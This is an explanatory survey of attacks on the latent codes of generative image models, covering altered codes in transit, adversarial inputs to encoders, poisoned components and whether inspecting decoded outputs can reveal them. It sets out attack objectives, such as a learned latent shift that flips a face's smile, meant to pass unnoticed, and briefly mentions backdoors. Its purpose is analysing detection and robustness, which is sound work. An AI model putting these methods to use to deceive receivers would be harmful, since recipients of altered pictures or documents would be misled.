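# Can inspecting a generative model's outputs reveal attacks on its latent representations?

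## What does a decoded output show, and what does the latent code hold?

A generative model produces new data, such as pictures or speech, that resembles its training data. Many generative models work on a latent code (or latent representation), a compact set of numbers or tokens that stands for the picture or sound, rather than directly on pixels or sound waves. An encoder network turns an input into a latent code, and a decoder network turns a code into an output. Encoding a picture and then decoding the result produces a reconstruction of the picture.

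People look at decoded outputs but rarely at the codes, which are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, and an attacker may be able to exploit that. In *LatentPoison*, Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017) altered the codes of face pictures between encoder and decoder and claimed that "an agent that looks at the outputs of a decoder would remain oblivious" to the attack. Whether they are right depends on the attack, since an intruder can also interfere outside the code, and on what the inspector has besides the output.

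### One picture, there and back

A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey of image generators (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The standard encoder for this kind of work shrinks each side by a factor of eight, leaving a grid of 64 × 64 positions with a short list of numbers at each. A generator that works on this grid has 64 times fewer positions to process. The decoder then turns the grid back into a picture of 786,432 numbers.

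The early attacks on such systems targeted one design in particular, the variational autoencoder (VAE), which comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE's encoder does not output a single code. For each number in the code it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program draws the actual number at random from the bell curve that these two describe. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together so as to maximise, for each training picture x,

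$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here z is the code, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the picture x, and p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution over pictures for the code z. The prior, p(z), is a distribution over codes that the designer chooses in advance, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every number in the code. Training minimises the VAE loss, which is the negative of the whole expression.

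The part with log p(x|z), called the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder makes x probable given a code drawn for x. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows that if the decoder's distribution is a bell curve around its output, the term reduces to the squared difference between the input and output pictures, with smaller differences making the term higher.

The KL part measures how far the encoder's bell curves for this one picture stray from the prior, the standard bell curve. Each number in the code, with mean μ and spread σ, adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1. A mean of 3 with the standard spread adds 4.5, and a mean of 0 with a spread of only 0.1 adds about 1.8. Training therefore pulls the codes of all pictures towards the same central region and keeps each of them a little blurred, except where separating them improves the reconstruction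 term by more than it worsens the divergence term. Without the divergence term, the model can give every picture its own narrow, remote point, which *Mathematics of Data Science* calls a "fractured" latent space.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the divergence term keeps the space of codes continuous and complete, so that a point drawn at random decodes to a new and plausible sample. But if most points in the central region decode to ordinary pictures, a code that somebody has moved within that region will probably decode to one too, so a good-looking output is weak evidence that the decoder received the code the encoder produced.

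### Tokenizers

A tokenizer is an encoder whose code is a sequence of entries from a finite set, the codebook. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, the model from which most image tokenizers descend. Its encoder produces a vector at each position of a grid, and the model replaces each vector with the nearest one in the codebook, so storing or sending the image requires only one index per position. The VQ-VAE compressed images of 128 × 128 pixels to a grid of 32 × 32 tokens with a codebook of 512 entries. Each token takes 9 bits, so the whole image takes 9,216 bits, about 42.6 times fewer than the original.

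With a uniform prior over the K codebook entries, the KL divergence in the loss is log K whatever the encoder does, so it has no effect on training. Van den Oord and colleagues replaced it with two terms that pull the codebook vectors and the encoder's outputs towards each other.

An attacker can adjust a continuous code by a small amount in any direction. *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), which compares continuous and discrete codes, notes that continuous ones are well suited to editing by gradient, which means computing which small change moves the output the desired way. In a discrete code, an attacker can only replace one token with another. The replacement is also a valid codebook entry, so a check that every token is in the codebook would not detect the change.

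### Where these systems run

Image generation is the most visible use of latent codes. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained a generator entirely on an autoencoder's codes and used the decoder to turn its results into pixels. Stable Diffusion uses this design. The choice of code is still unsettled. Wu and colleagues find both tokenizers and several kinds of VAE in the technical reports of 2026. *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues for discrete codes but describes continuous ones as still dominant.

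ISO (2025) published the core of JPEG AI, an image format based on learned encoders and decoders, in September 2025, and describes it as serving both human and machine vision. According to the review *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), the standard also considers processing the compressed representation directly, without first decoding an image. *Perception-Oriented Latent Coding for High-Performance Compressed Domain Semantic Inference* (2025) gives an example in which a small adapter connects the image coder to existing vision models, so that they can run on the latent code. A downstream model is a classifier, planner or other model that uses the latent code or the decoded output.

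Errors in a generated image can do more obvious harm in medicine than in most fields. Sun and colleagues list healthcare among the applications of generative models, and Wu and colleagues cite medical imaging as a case where designs without an encoder are attractive because they avoid reconstruction artefacts. Agents can also plan over latent codes. *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (2022) describes a planner that searches over the codes of a VQ-VAE and can act on a decoded result without anyone looking at it.

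### Four points of attack

An attacker can use an adversarial input, which has a small change designed to move its latent code where the attacker wants it. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagine two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of pictures. The attacker puts an altered photograph of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes it and encodes it without knowing about the change, and the receiver's decoder produces a different picture, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. The attacker does not need access to the channel between them. The same thing can happen when someone stores compressed pictures and decodes them later.

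In the attack by Creswell and colleagues, the attacker leaves the picture unchanged and alters its code in transit, after encoding and before decoding. The attacker must control the channel or the storage, which the kitten attack does not require, but can succeed with less knowledge of the model. Creswell and colleagues needed the codes and a classifier's output, but not access to the VAE's weights.

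An attacker can also target the weights by changing an encoder, a decoder or a downstream model before anyone uses it. This literature would call the result a poisoned model, and the sections below call it an altered component. Sun and colleagues describe two routes, crafting samples in the training data and interfering with the model's structure, such as its loss function. Either can include a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour activated by a rare input called the trigger. Until then, the model's outputs are the same as the clean model's, or nearly the same.

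Finally, an attacker may want to change a downstream model's decision, such as a label or a planned movement, and may not care about the decoded picture. If the downstream model takes the latent code directly as input, its decision doesn't depend on the picture, so an attack on the decision may leave the picture unchanged.

Sun and colleagues divide the field differently, into the training data, the latent code, the decoder, the encoder and the generated data. They also cover theft, where the attacker wants to recover the training data or copy the model. Theft doesn't change the outputs, so inspecting them can't reveal it, and it is not discussed further.

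### Plausible and faithful

An output is plausible if it looks like ordinary data, and faithful if it matches the input it represents. Suppose a photograph shows a woman smiling, and someone alters its latent code so that the decoder produces her with a straight face. The output is plausible, since many ordinary photographs show people who are not smiling. Inspecting it alone would not reveal the change, but comparing it with the original photograph would.

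Creswell and colleagues wanted the content of the picture to change detectably while the picture stayed consistent with untampered ones. Not every attack achieves this. Sun and colleagues distinguish attacks that only degrade the output from attacks that produce a chosen one, and they divide the chosen outputs into those inside the model's normal range and those outside it. If the model generates faces, a smeared face or a shoe fails the plausibility test, but a face chosen by the attacker passes.

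Developers of modern decoders also train them to produce plausible output. Rombach and colleagues added an adversarial objective to their autoencoder's training, in which a second network learns to tell real image patches from reconstructed ones, to enforce "local realism" and avoid blur. A decoder trained this way tends to produce crisp, natural texture whatever code it receives, so an inspector can learn little from crispness about where the code came from.

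FID, the field's usual metric, has a similar limitation. It compares the statistics of two whole sets of images, and lower is better. Yu and colleagues report that their tokenizer, with 65,536 bits per image, reaches a reconstruction FID of 0.33, compared with 0.62 for Stable Diffusion's VAE. But shuffling the reconstructions so that every original had the wrong partner would not change the score. FID is a fair measure of how natural the outputs look as a group, but checking that a particular face kept its smile requires comparing each output with its own input.

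Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and even a system that no one has attacked reconstructs its input imperfectly. In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues compressed frames from a three-dimensional game-like environment into three tokens, or 27 bits. The reconstructions kept the room layout and the nearby walls, but the decoder generated new texture. Their speech reconstructions kept the words but altered the intonation. Whether that is faithful enough depends on the use. It wouldn't affect a transcript, but it would ruin a recording meant to show that the speaker was being sarcastic. Any test of faithfulness therefore needs a tolerance, and an attacker can try to keep a change within it.

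### What the inspector holds

Which of these tests an inspector can run depends on access. The inspector may be a person or a program.

| The inspector holds | What the inspector can check |
|---|---|
| The output alone | Whether it looks like ordinary data |
| The output and the original input | Whether the two match |
| The latent codes | Whether a code resembles the codes of ordinary inputs |
| The weights | Whether a component is the one its maker released, and whether it hides unwanted behaviour |

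From here on, output inspection means any check made with the decoded outputs but without the latent codes. It covers the top two rows, which differ greatly in what a checker can detect. No one can see from the output alone that the smile is missing, but anyone comparing it with the original would easily notice, just as they would notice that the kitten had turned into a demand for money.

The original is often unavailable for comparison. The receiver of a compressed picture has only the code, because sending the original would defeat the purpose of compressing it. A picture generated from a written prompt never had an original. The closest substitute is the prompt, which leaves most of the picture unspecified.

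Someone who has the latent codes, the original input and a trusted encoder can check the codes directly by encoding the input again and comparing the results. For a VQ-VAE, the two codes should match exactly, because the nearest codebook entry does not change from run to run. A VAE that samples its codes at random produces slightly different numbers each time, so the comparison must allow for small differences.

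A row in the table does not necessarily include the rows above it. For example, Rombach and colleagues released their trained autoencoders, so anyone can examine the weights, but doing so reveals nothing about a latent code that an intruder altered on its way to the decoder.

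## Can a latent code be changed in transit and still decode to an ordinary picture?

Researchers have published convincing pictures decoded from altered latent codes, first with changes to smiles on faces and later to whole animals, but few measurements. Random changes and attempts to wreck the picture usually leave visible damage, but a change aimed at one feature can leave the rest of the picture much as it was.

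### One shift for nearly every face

Creswell and colleagues trained a VAE on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 colour photographs of faces, and kept 100 for testing. Each photograph is 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, which the encoder compresses into a code of 200 numbers. Each face has a label, 1 for smiling and 0 for not smiling. The attacker wants the receiver to see a similar face with the opposite expression.

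Most earlier attacks required a new calculation for every picture. Here the attacker computes a single list of 200 numbers in advance, Δz, and can then use it on almost any code, adding it to switch the expression one way and subtracting it to switch the expression the other way. To find this shift, Creswell and colleagues minimised

$$J(\Delta z) = \mathrm{BCE}\big(1-y,\; C(D(z+\Delta z))\big) + \lVert \Delta z \rVert_p$$

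where z is the code of a training face, y is its label, D is the decoder, and C is a classifier whose output runs from 0 (not smiling) to 1 (smiling). BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the score that the classifier gives to the label the attacker wants. If the attacker wants a smile, a classifier output of 0.5 costs 0.69 and an output of 0.98 costs only 0.02.

The second term penalises the size of the shift. With p = 2 (the L2 penalty), it is the length of Δz. With p = 1 (the L1 penalty), it is the sum of the absolute values of Δz's 200 entries. The L1 penalty tends to leave most of these entries near zero, so the attack alters only a few numbers in the code. The reasoning was that a receiver is less likely to notice a small or sparse change.

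The attacker relies on the size penalty to keep the altered code in a region where the decoder produces faces, because the formula has no term for how natural a face looks. The penalty appeared to help in the experiments.

One shift works on so many faces because the latent space of a VAE is nearly linear. Points along a straight line between the codes of two pictures decode to pictures that change smoothly from the first to the second. If the codes of smiling faces mostly lie in the same direction from the codes of unsmiling ones, a step in that direction adds a smile to most faces. Creswell and colleagues also tried multiplying the code instead of adding to it. That worked less well, and it often intensified the smile on faces that the classifier already counted as smiling.

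They ran the attack in three settings, each with both penalties. In the first, the attacker learns the shift for an already trained VAE, without smile labels. In the second, the attacker learns the shift while the VAE is still training. The third is like the second, except that training also rewards the VAE for reconstructions that the classifier labels correctly, which encourages it to separate smiles from other expressions in the code. Only the first is purely an attack in transit, since the other two assume the attacker is present during training.

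### How the altered faces scored

A classifier separate from the one used to learn the shift scored the results. Confidence is the classifier's output for a face that should be smiling, and one minus that output for a face that should not. It was more confident about unsmiling originals (0.93) than smiling ones (0.80), so Creswell and colleagues compared altered smiles with untouched smiles, and altered unsmiling faces with untouched unsmiling ones. They treated a small gap in confidence as a sign that the attack would be hard to detect.

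| Setting | Penalty | Smile, untouched | Smile, altered | Gap | No smile, untouched | No smile, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained VAE | L2 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Trained VAE | L1 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Shift learned during training | L2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Shift learned during training | L1 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
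| Training with labels | L2 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Training with labels | L1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.07 |

("Untouched" here means a reconstruction from a code that nobody altered.)

The attack clearly changed the expression, but it kept the classifier's confidence "approximately equal", in the abstract's words, only in some settings. Eight of the twelve confidence gaps are 0.10 or less. The other four, from 0.11 to 0.20, all come from adding a smile. Creswell and colleagues describe adding a smile as the stealthier direction, but it produced the larger gap in five of their six experiments.

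Differences of a few hundredths probably mean little. In the first setting the penalty doesn't affect the VAE, yet untouched smiles score 0.79 in one experiment and 0.87 in the other. If two runs can differ by 0.08 without an attack, it is hard to rank attacks whose gaps are 0.07 and 0.10.

The altered faces scored higher than the untouched ones in ten of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other two. The attacker optimises the shift against a smile classifier, so the altered codes decode to unusually clear smiles. Creswell and colleagues acknowledge that this could reveal the attack and suggest flagging outputs when the classifier's uncertainty passes a threshold. They did not build or test such a detector.

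It might also work less well than a gap of 0.19 suggests. The figure of 0.79 is an average over every reconstruction whose original had the smile label, including any that the classifier took for unsmiling. A receiver doesn't know the original labels and can only look at the faces that the classifier calls smiling. Their average score must be higher than 0.79 if the classifier missed any smiles, and a single score of 0.98 would not be unusual among them.

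A more basic problem is that the score measures only smiling, so a clear grin on a smeared face that no viewer would accept as natural might well score 0.98. The evidence that the altered faces look ordinary is therefore the printed examples, which Creswell and colleagues chose at random. They didn't test whether people or a trained classifier could tell altered outputs from untouched ones. Their claim that an agent looking at the outputs "would remain oblivious" goes well beyond this evidence.

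The claim also fails for anyone who has the original photograph. Creswell and colleagues printed reconstructions beside the altered versions and remarked that the success of the attack is obvious in most cases. Their appendix also considers testing the code against the VAE's prior, which requires access to the codes. The experiment makes it plausible that someone who sees only the output would not notice an altered smile, but it gives no detection rate.

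### From a cat to a tiger

Latent codes may soon travel over real communication links between encoder and decoder. In semantic communication, a proposed kind of transmission, the sender transmits the meaning the receiver needs instead of every bit of the original data. *Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys its use with satellites, high-altitude platforms and drones, where bandwidth is scarce. A satellite might send an outline of a flooded area instead of the whole photograph, or a compact signal from which a generative model on the ground rebuilds the picture. The same latent code could pass over several links between satellites and ground stations without anyone decoding it on the way. The survey lists the lack of a single trusted operator among the structural constraints of these networks, so an attacker in the middle is a reasonable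 concern.

Xi and Zhu (2025) studied such an attacker in *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication*. They assume that all devices share a standard encoder and decoder, as phones today share standard transmission codes, and that the attacker knows both. The attacker can read and replace the code in transit but can't alter the models. The attacker tries to make the code decode to a picture that matches a written description they chose, while keeping the code similar to an ordinary one.

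They propose two methods. The first edits the intercepted code with a latent diffusion model, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion. The second adjusts the code directly, without a generator, so that the decoded picture scores well on CLIP, a model that rates how closely a picture and a text match. Unlike the attack on smiles, the second method requires the decoder itself.

Xi and Zhu used four tokenizers, with pictures of 256 × 256 pixels:

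- VQGAN, a convolutional design;
- TiTok, which can compress a picture into as few as 32 tokens;
- One-D-Piece, which varies the number of tokens according to the quality required;
- IBQ, which uses a large codebook.

They modelled the channel as an error-free digital link, so any change in the decoded picture came from the attack. With the first method, they show decoded pictures of a tiger, a ship, a green apple, a cat, a sheep and a dog. With the second, they show dogs and a tiger on all four tokenizers, and describe the results as "dog-like or tiger-like", with realistic textures and backgrounds.

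This is a much larger change than a smile. If the examples are typical, an attacker can replace the subject of a picture and still get a plausible output, even when the code is a sequence of tokens. But Xi and Zhu publish only pictures, with no success rate, measure of image quality, or number of attempts, so their results show that the attack can work but not how often. They also planned to test receivers that predict labels, but report results only for receivers that rebuild images.

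Xi and Zhu also conclude that the attacks are difficult to detect "using simple distributional tests", meaning tests of whether a set of codes has the same statistics as ordinary codes. But they report no comparison of attacked and ordinary codes, and no detection rate or false-alarm rate for any check of the codes or the outputs.

Xi and Zhu argue that the first method's edited codes should have the statistics of ordinary ones, because a diffusion model learns to produce codes with those statistics. That is a good reason to expect the attack to be hard to detect, though diffusion models only approximate the statistics they learn. The argument doesn't apply to the second method, because repeatedly adjusting a code to raise a score can make the code statistically unusual. Xi and Zhu describe these adjustments as small continuous steps and don't explain how the result is converted back to valid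 codebook entries. If it isn't, a receiver could detect the change by checking the code against the codebook.

Both methods would fail if the receiver could confirm that the code came from the sender unchanged. Xi and Zhu call for this kind of authentication, and *SignDeepSC* (2026) describes a version for text that sends a signature over a separate channel.

### Changes that damage the picture

When Xi and Zhu added noise to a code, the decoder produced blurred, distorted or noisy pictures, with artefacts they describe as easy to detect. Random changes to a code far outnumber meaningful ones, so an attacker has to search for a meaningful change rather than just add noise.

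In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) describe two reasons why VAEs decode some codes badly. Gaps in the training data can leave holes in the latent space, where the decoder has learned nothing useful. Codes far from the centre of the prior also tend to decode to poor pictures, since training rarely covers them. The divergence term in a VAE's loss reduces these problems but does not remove them.

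Their own attacks were meant to spoil the picture. They trained VAEs on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), with codes of 10, 30 and 128 numbers. In the first attack, they limited the size of the change to ε and searched for the code whose decoded picture differed most from the untouched reconstruction. In the second, they aimed for an entirely black picture.

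In both cases the damage grew with the limit, ε. As ε rose, the pictures scored lower on SSIM, which measures structural similarity, and higher on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. At ε = 1.0 the second attack turned the digits almost completely black, which a receiver expecting a handwritten digit would notice at once.

SSIM and LPIPS compare the output with the untouched reconstruction, so they measure faithfulness, not plausibility. An attack that turned a neat 8 into a neat 3 would make both scores worse. The main evidence that such attacks can be detected from the output alone is again the printed pictures, in which Lu and Chen also observe a loss of quality. The all-black digits are clearly corrupted, but the faces and clothing are less clear-cut because Lu and Chen did not ask anyone to judge them without the originals.

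A small change to the code could be enough to cause visible damage. Lu and Chen describe the average changes to the digit codes at ε = 0.5 as tiny, although the effect on the pictures was already significant. At ε = 1.0, the changes needed for black digits were substantial. Inspecting only the output may therefore work better than inspecting only the code, at least when the attacker just wants to do damage.

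The structure of the code also affects how easily an attacker can do this. Some VAEs have a training objective that encourages disentanglement, meaning that each number in the code controls a separate feature. Lu and Chen varied the strength of this objective on the digits. They measured robustness as the area between the curve of picture quality against ε and a fixed limit line, with a larger area meaning a more robust model. When they raised the strength from 1 to 50, the area fell by about 12% for SSIM and 14% for LPIPS. They conclude that disentanglement makes the code easier to attack. Their target was a black picture, but a code with a separate number for smiling would probably help an attacker who wanted to change only the smile.

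### How strong does an attack have to be?

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* that an attacker must make a large change to the code if the decoder is sufficiently smooth. They consider a radio link on which the attacker adds a signal to the one carrying the code, and they measure the attacker's effort by the power of the added signal.

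Let x be the original picture, r the code as it arrives with ordinary channel noise, g the decoder, and s the attacker's addition. A decoder has bounded sensitivity, or is Lipschitz continuous, if there is a number G such that for any two codes r and r′

$$\lVert g(r)-g(r')\rVert \le G\,\lVert r-r'\rVert$$

The bars stand for ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If G is 10, a change of length 1 in the code can change the picture by at most 10.

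The distance from the attacked picture to the original can't exceed the distance from the attacked picture to the unattacked one plus the distance from the unattacked one to the original:

$$\lVert g(r+s)-x\rVert \le \lVert g(r+s)-g(r)\rVert + \lVert g(r)-x\rVert \le G\,\lVert s\rVert + \lVert g(r)-x\rVert$$

Write D₁ for the squared error with the attack, D₀ for the squared error without it, and ρ = ‖s‖² for the attack power. Then √D₁ ≤ G√ρ + √D₀. If the attack makes the error larger, rearranging gives

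$$\rho \ge \frac{\left(\sqrt{D_1}-\sqrt{D_0}\right)^2}{G^2}$$

Zhang and colleagues reach the same inequality through a longer derivation that treats the decoder as approximately linear for small attacks. The shorter derivation doesn't need that approximation.

Take an invented example of a 64 × 64 colour face whose values run from 0 to 1, and a decoder with G = 10. Suppose each of the face's 12,288 values is off by 0.05 without an attack, so D₀ is about 31 and its square root about 5.5. An attacker who wants to spoil the whole picture, with every value off by 0.3, needs a D₁ of about 1,106, whose square root is about 33.3. The attack power must then be at least (33.3 − 5.5)²/100, or about 7.7.

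Now suppose the attacker only wants to change the mouth, which covers 20 × 10 pixels, or 600 values. If those are off by 0.3 and all the others stay at 0.05, D₁ is only about 83, and the minimum power comes to 0.13. By this bound, spoiling the picture requires at least 60 times as much power as the minimum for changing the mouth. (Neither figure guarantees success, since the inequality only gives a level below which the attack must fail.)

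The argument is therefore much better at ruling out a badly damaged picture than at ruling out a small change such as an altered smile, because squared error measures how much the pixels change regardless of what the change means. In a medical scan or a photograph of a road sign, an attacker may be able to change the few pixels that matter most while adding very little squared error.

Zhang and colleagues add a reason to expect G to be small. Their encoder and decoder train together with simulated channel noise, and a decoder that overreacts to small changes would do badly under noise. If the code has N numbers, each with noise of variance σ², they state that D₀ is at most Nσ²G². Substituting this into the inequality gives

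$$\rho \ge \left(\frac{\sqrt{D_1}}{G}-\sqrt{N\sigma^2}\right)^2$$

for targets large enough that the part in brackets is positive. The proof has a gap, however. The error without an attack consists of the error caused by noise and the error that the system would make even on a perfect channel, and the proof drops the latter without justification. In a system that compresses pictures to a quarter of their size, as theirs does, some error will remain on a perfect channel. D₀ can then exceed the stated limit, and the true minimum attack power may be lower than this second formula suggests. The first inequality, which uses the actual value of D₀, is unaffected.

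Training with noise also doesn't guarantee a small G. It penalizes sensitivity averaged over random directions at ordinary codes, while G describes the worst direction at any code, and an attacker will look for that direction. Zhang and colleagues persuasively explain why noise training helps, but their reasoning doesn't give a designer a value of G to rely on.

Zhang and colleagues directly measured the power needed by an attacker who knows the whole system and sees the received signal. For the task of transmitting small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, they compared the learned system with a conventional one that combines ordinary image compression and an error-correcting code. The attack had to cause a typical error of about 18% of the brightness range, which is heavy damage. At the same signal quality, the best attack they found needed a power of about 0.11 against the learned system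 and 0.0075 against the conventional one, a ratio of roughly 14. When they transmitted measurements of a radio channel instead of photographs, the ratio was about 16.

These results count against the common assumption that learned systems must be more fragile. They are less relevant to whether a receiver would notice an attack, because the attacker only wanted to cause a large error, and Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks that produce a plausible substitute. The power limit also matters only when the attacker has to add a signal to someone else's. Xi and Zhu's attacker replaces tokens on a digital link, where sending a very different token takes no more power than sending a similar one. The same is true of stored codes. The size of the change would still matter to a receiver who could compare the code with the original, but that receiver would not need the bound.

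Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, instead seek proofs for particular networks that a classifier will still label the decoded picture correctly. They set limits on the attacker's change to the code, on channel noise and on disturbances to the input such as blur. Verification software searches for any combination within those limits that makes the classifier mislabel the picture, for example by labelling a red traffic light green. If the software proves that none exists, the label is safe within those limits.

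The software proved 263 of 600 such statements. For the rest, it either found a successful attack or reached no answer. It proved about half of the statements for codes of 16 numbers but almost none for codes of 64, so Le and colleagues recommend compact codes. Part of the difference may arise because their limit applies to each number separately, which allows four times as much total power in the longer code.

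If the classifier recognises smiles, a successful proof of this kind would cover the attack on smiles by showing that no change within the limits can switch the classifier's answer. The proof would not rule out a change of hair colour, because the classifier has no label for hair colour.

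## Can a slightly altered input make the decoder show something else?

An attacker who can't access the latent code can still influence it by altering the picture before someone encodes it. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers altered images of digits and faces so that small VAEs decoded them as different digits and faces, although the sender could often have seen the alteration. By 2026 the same kind of substitution worked on full-size photographs, but it required a lot of computation. Most attacks on the encoders of image generators such as Stable Diffusion aim instead to make the output visibly bad.

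### Who could notice

In the kitten scenario of Kos and colleagues, the sender sees a kitten and the receiver sees a request for money. The sender doesn't normally decode the latent code before sending it, and the receiver has no original to compare the output with, so neither has reason to be suspicious if the substitute is something the sender might plausibly have sent. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) gives a more worrying example, in which the sender transmits a harmless contract and the receiver's decoder produces a different one.

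The sender could guard against this by decoding each code before sending it and comparing the result with the input. Checking that the code arrived unchanged would not help, because the receiver gets exactly the code the encoder produced. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) assumes an attacker who can change only the input, which a trusted third party then compresses, stores and transmits. The attacker may want a larger file, a distorted picture or a mistake by a downstream model. In the last case, the decoded picture may still look right.

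### Aiming at a label, an output or a code

Kos and colleagues search for an altered picture x* that stays close to the original x while moving the model towards the attacker's goal:

$$\min_{x^*}\; \lambda\, d(x, x^*) + \mathcal{L}(x^*)$$

Here d measures the difference between the two pictures, and λ sets its weight. They tried three versions of the loss 𝓛. In each, E is the encoder, D is the decoder, and x_t is the target picture the attacker wants the receiver to see.

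- The classifier attack uses a classifier that the attacker has trained on the codes. The loss is −log C_t(E(x*)), where C_t is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label.
- The output attack uses the VAE loss, but compares the decoded picture with the target's reconstruction instead of with the input. The loss is KL(q(z|x*) ‖ p(z)) + R(D(E(x*)), D(E(x_t))), where R is the reconstruction error.
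- The code attack ignores both labels and outputs. The loss is ‖E(x*) − E(x_t)‖, the distance between the altered picture's code and the target's code.

If the code attack succeeded perfectly, the altered input would have the same code as the target picture. The decoder would then produce the target's ordinary reconstruction, so inspecting the output could not reveal the attack.

Kos and colleagues ran the attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and faces (CelebA). Their main results are for a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with an added adversarial objective, like the autoencoder of Rombach and colleagues. For the digits, they tried to turn every digit into each of the nine others. To score the results automatically, they encoded each decoded output again and had a classifier label the new code. The table gives the average over all 90 pairs of digits, calculated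 from their published success rates. The ranges come from different choices of target.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 22% | no effective setting found |
| Output | 76–84% | 3% |
| Code | 76–78% | 51% |

The classifier attack did badly because the classifier was much easier to fool than the decoder. The classifier gave the attacker's label to almost every altered digit, but the decoded pictures often showed some other digit or nothing recognisable. Kos and colleagues found that the classifier sometimes assigns a confident label to a code far from any in the training data, and the decoder can't turn such a code into a plausible picture. A receiver might well notice an implausible picture.

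Kos and colleagues also judged 100 decoded house-number pictures by eye, counting about 85 convincing zeros from the code attack and about 5 from the output attack. On faces, the output attack did better, coming closer to the target face while changing the input slightly less. The two attacks were about equal on handwritten digits. Their summary that the code attack "consistently gives the best results" therefore holds only for house numbers. The code attack was faster, though, because it doesn't have to run the decoder at every step. It took about 4 minutes to alter a thousand digits, compared with 12 for the output attack.

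The choice of target also mattered. When Kos and colleagues altered images of other digits to target the code of one particular handwritten 8, the classifier never labeled the decoded images as 8s. For every original digit except 0, though, it always labeled the decoded image as a different digit. An attacker who wants any wrong digit therefore has an easier task than one who wants a specific digit.

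The sender might have noticed some of these attacks. Of 12 altered house numbers that Kos and colleagues printed, 11 decoded to the attacker's zero, but two already looked like zeros before encoding and two more could pass for either digit. The alterations were not just noise, however, since random noise of the same strength left the reconstructions of handwritten digits almost unchanged.

### What the attacker pays in visible changes

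Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much an attacker must change the input to bring the output near a target. They used a code attack on pictures of handwritten digits and house numbers, comparing codes by KL divergence. They ran the attack on each of 25 pairs of original and target pictures with 100 different penalties on changes to the input.

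Tabacof and colleagues found that the output approached the target roughly in proportion to the change in the input, until it could get no closer. They had expected a point where a small extra change suddenly flipped the output. Changes as small as those that fool classifiers left the reconstruction essentially the same. They found the same proportionality inside classifiers, in the raw scores before the last step turns them into probabilities. That step, which a decoder lacks, converts a modest change in score into a large change in probability, so a classifier's label can flip abruptly.

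VAEs resisted the attacks slightly better than ordinary autoencoders, which give each picture a single fixed code. When Tabacof and colleagues attacked the output directly, they could only blur it. Kos and colleagues found something similar on house numbers, but not on handwritten digits and faces.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues turned this trade-off into a single score. Write r(x) for the reconstruction of a picture x. The change in the input, u, and the remaining distance to the target, v, are

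$$u=\frac{\lVert x^*-x\rVert}{\lVert x_t-x\rVert},\qquad v=\frac{\lVert r(x^*)-x_t\rVert-\lVert r(x_t)-x_t\rVert}{\lVert r(x)-x_t\rVert-\lVert r(x_t)-x_t\rVert}$$

At u = 1 the attacker has changed the picture as much as replacing it with the target would. At v = 1 the output is no closer to the target than the reconstruction of the unaltered picture, and at v = 0 it is as close as the model can produce. The score is the area under the curve of v against u, so a model that resists the attack perfectly scores 1. If v falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at u = h, the area is h/2, so a score of 0.25 would mean the attacker has to change the picture half as much as replacing it would.

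They tested 20 pairs of pictures from each of the three datasets that Kos and colleagues used. The models included DRAW, a VAE that builds a picture in steps and can use attention to focus on one patch at a time.

| Model | Score, code attack | Score, output attack |
|---|---|---|
| VAE with fully connected layers | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, without attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
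| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 0.95 | 0.47 |

DRAW with attention resisted best, though its score halved when the attack aimed at the output instead of the code. An attacker can choose whichever attack works better, so the lower score in each row is the one to compare. By that measure, DRAW without attention was no stronger than the simplest VAE, although it scored very well against the code attack.

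Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues inspected the results by eye and found no attack that reproduced the target well without immediately visible changes to the input. At least for these models, a sender who looked carefully at the input would have had a good chance of noticing the changes.

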